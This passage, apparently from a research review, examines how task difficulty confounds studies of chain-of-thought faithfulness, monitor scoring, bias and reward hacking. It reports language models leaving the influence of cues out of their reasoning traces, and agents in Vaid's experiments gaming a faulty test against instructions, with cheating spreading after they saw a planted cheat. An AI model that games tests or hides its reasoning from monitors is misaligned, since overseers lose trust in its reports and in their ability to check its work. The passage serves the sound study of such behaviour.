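Comparing an easier exam with a harder one can't isolate difficulty, because the exams differ in subject and style. The comparison also counts only questions where the hint changed the answer. On an easy exam, these may be the few questions that confuse the model, while on a hard exam they may be typical. A fairer comparison would give the model easier and harder versions of the same questions, with the same hints.

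The same selection affects comparisons between models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that when a cue influenced DeepSeek-R1's answer to an MMLU question, the model described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The cues probably didn't influence both models on the same questions, so difficulty could contribute to the gap. But difficulty could explain the whole gap only if both models mentioned cues at most 7% of the time on some questions and at least 59% of the time on others. That seems unlikely, and researchers could check by counting only questions where both models followed the cue.

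*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures with people's judgments of whether reasoning traces were faithful. Predicting that a trace was unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built measure, because 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers. Only a language model acting as a judge did better, with 0.782.

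The purpose-built measures reached 0.63 to 0.67 on right answers but were not detectably better than chance on wrong ones. Their apparent ability to detect unfaithfulness therefore depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Difficulty may explain this, since hard questions produce more wrong answers, but separating traces by correctness doesn't hold difficulty fixed. It can also introduce a new bias if unfaithful reasoning leads to errors.

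*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that unfaithful traces are usually longer than faithful ones. Difficulty could also explain this difference. Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, and most of the unfaithful traces in Angdembay and colleagues' data had wrong answers.

### Whether a monitor can detect misbehavior

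Monitorability is how well a reader of a trace, usually another language model, can detect misbehavior or some other property of interest. It differs from faithfulness because a trace can be accurate and still omit what the monitor is meant to detect.

OpenAI's Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that longer traces are generally more monitorable, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). This and the finding that unfaithful traces are longer could both be true. A long trace gives the monitor more to read, even if long traces are more common on questions where the model's reasoning goes wrong.

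If a model sets the length of its own reasoning traces, task difficulty could produce a link between length and monitorability, because the model may have to write out steps on a hard task that it could skip on an easy one. A developer can learn whether making traces longer would make a model easier to monitor only by running an experiment that randomly assigns more or less reasoning effort.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* compares DiffusionGemma with the corresponding Gemma model on the same evaluations. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces, but the two models were about equally monitorable. The paper treats length as a possible confounder that might have put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage. Length could also be a mediator, because writing less is part of how DiffusionGemma works. A developer choosing between the models should use the unadjusted comparison, but a researcher who wants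 to know whether DiffusionGemma's traces are more informative per token needs to account for length.

Scoring methods differ in how they handle difficulty. One common score multiplies the share of affected runs that the monitor flags by the share of unaffected runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of affected runs and 10% of unaffected ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses this score but leaves out cases where changing the prompt altered the model's behavior less than 5% of the time.

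*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that holds the question fixed. Suppose a model passes a question in a share *p*<sub>0</sub> of its runs without a hint in the prompt, and in a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of its runs with one. At least (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub> of the passes with the hint must be due to the hint. The score is the share of passes with the hint that the monitor flags, divided by this minimum and capped at 1.

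Difficulty still affects the result. If a hint raises the pass rate from 10% to 90%, at least 89% of the passes are due to it, and a monitor that flags 5% of runs at random scores 0.06. If the hint raises the pass rate from 95% to 100%, at least 5% of the passes are due to it, and the same random monitor gets a perfect score. The average also includes only questions where the hint helped, and these may differ between models. Two models could therefore get different scores even if their traces were equally informative.

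The choice of tasks also matters for descriptive claims. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning trace and whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on challenging benchmarks. They might do worse on easy tasks, because a model can solve those without writing down every step. This is a concern if the misbehavior is easy, since a model may not need to write anything to choose a forbidden shortcut.

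### Long traces and biased answers

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BIASTRACE*, studied which kinds of reasoning precede socially biased answers, using 31,372 questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". They counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched a stereotype. In the analysis of two Qwen3 models, 0.72% of runs gave biased answers.

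The best predictor of a biased answer was "overthinking", which includes returning to the same answer option more than three times. Traces with overthinking averaged 885 tokens, and traces without it averaged 378. Ramineni and colleagues adjusted for the model, the social category, the prompt's wording and whether the question gave enough information. When they also adjusted for trace length, overthinking still had an odds ratio of 2.47, and length had an odds ratio of 4.09.

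This adjustment separates overthinking from length, but not from the difficulty of individual questions. The analysis includes terms for the two prompt templates and the type of question, but the paper doesn't describe any for individual questions. Some questions may have a more tempting stereotype or more confusing text, which could cause both hesitation and biased answers, so accounting for difficulty could change the conclusion.

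The existing data would allow a better test, because each question has four Qwen3 runs, one for each combination of two models and two prompts. A researcher could compare runs of the same question, adjusting for model and prompt. Only about 900 runs ended in a biased answer, so at most about 900 questions would contribute to the comparison, but that may be enough to detect an odds ratio of 2.47.

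The reasoning-effort results suggest that longer reasoning doesn't always increase bias. Ramineni and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort on the same questions. Medium effort produced longer traces (86 tokens on average, compared with 24) and fewer biased answers. As in the dispute about inconsistent errors, the results for imposed and natural length differ. But they come from different models, and even the longer GPT-OSS traces were far shorter than Qwen3's, so longer reasoning could still increase bias at Qwen3's lengths.

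In another test, the researchers did hold the question fixed. For each of four other models, they sampled eight answers to each of 1,100 questions, removed those whose traces a judge had flagged as likely to lead to bias, and took a majority vote among the rest. This lowered the rate of biased answers for every model compared with a vote among all eight, for example from 12.4% to 7.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

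Difficulty can't explain this improvement, but as with choosing runs by their failed steps, the improvement doesn't show that overthinking causes bias. A trace usually leads up to its answer, so the judge may just have recognized which answer was coming.

### An experiment on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents cheat more after seeing other agents cheat. Observational data would be hard to interpret because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. Vaid avoided this confounder by controlling what each agent saw.

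The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In some conditions, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work, in which Vaid had planted a cheat.

In one experiment, Vaid varied how many cheats the record showed as accepted. Going from none to one raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% for another. In a separate experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%, although the agents saw the same cheat.

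Agents in every condition worked on the same problems, and Vaid compared the conditions within each problem before combining the results, so difficulty can't explain the effect of seeing a cheat. A teammate's cheat could have this effect in at least two ways, by suggesting that cheating is acceptable and by showing how to do it. Cheating rose from 4 to 12 of 60 agents when Vaid showed them a working cheat without saying where it came from, so the demonstration probably matters too.

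Difficulty could still affect comparisons between models, since a model might follow the rule only because it can't work out how to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. Vaid thinks inability is unlikely to be the reason, because the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

In a widely quoted result from networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These were not assigned groups, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and the agents themselves determined who else had a cheating neighbor. Cheating also became more common over the rounds, and part of that increase might have happened without copying. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those with an empty record.

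Cheating in the networks depended heavily on the problem. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network again contained a planted cheater. If the 44% and 2% combine both problems, the second problem widens the gap by adding mostly agents with no cheating neighbor and no inclination to cheat.

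The assigned comparisons are also limited in how far they generalize. Most used 84 agents per condition, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. They establish that seeing a cheat caused more cheating on those problems, but 14 problems are a small sample of the work agents do.
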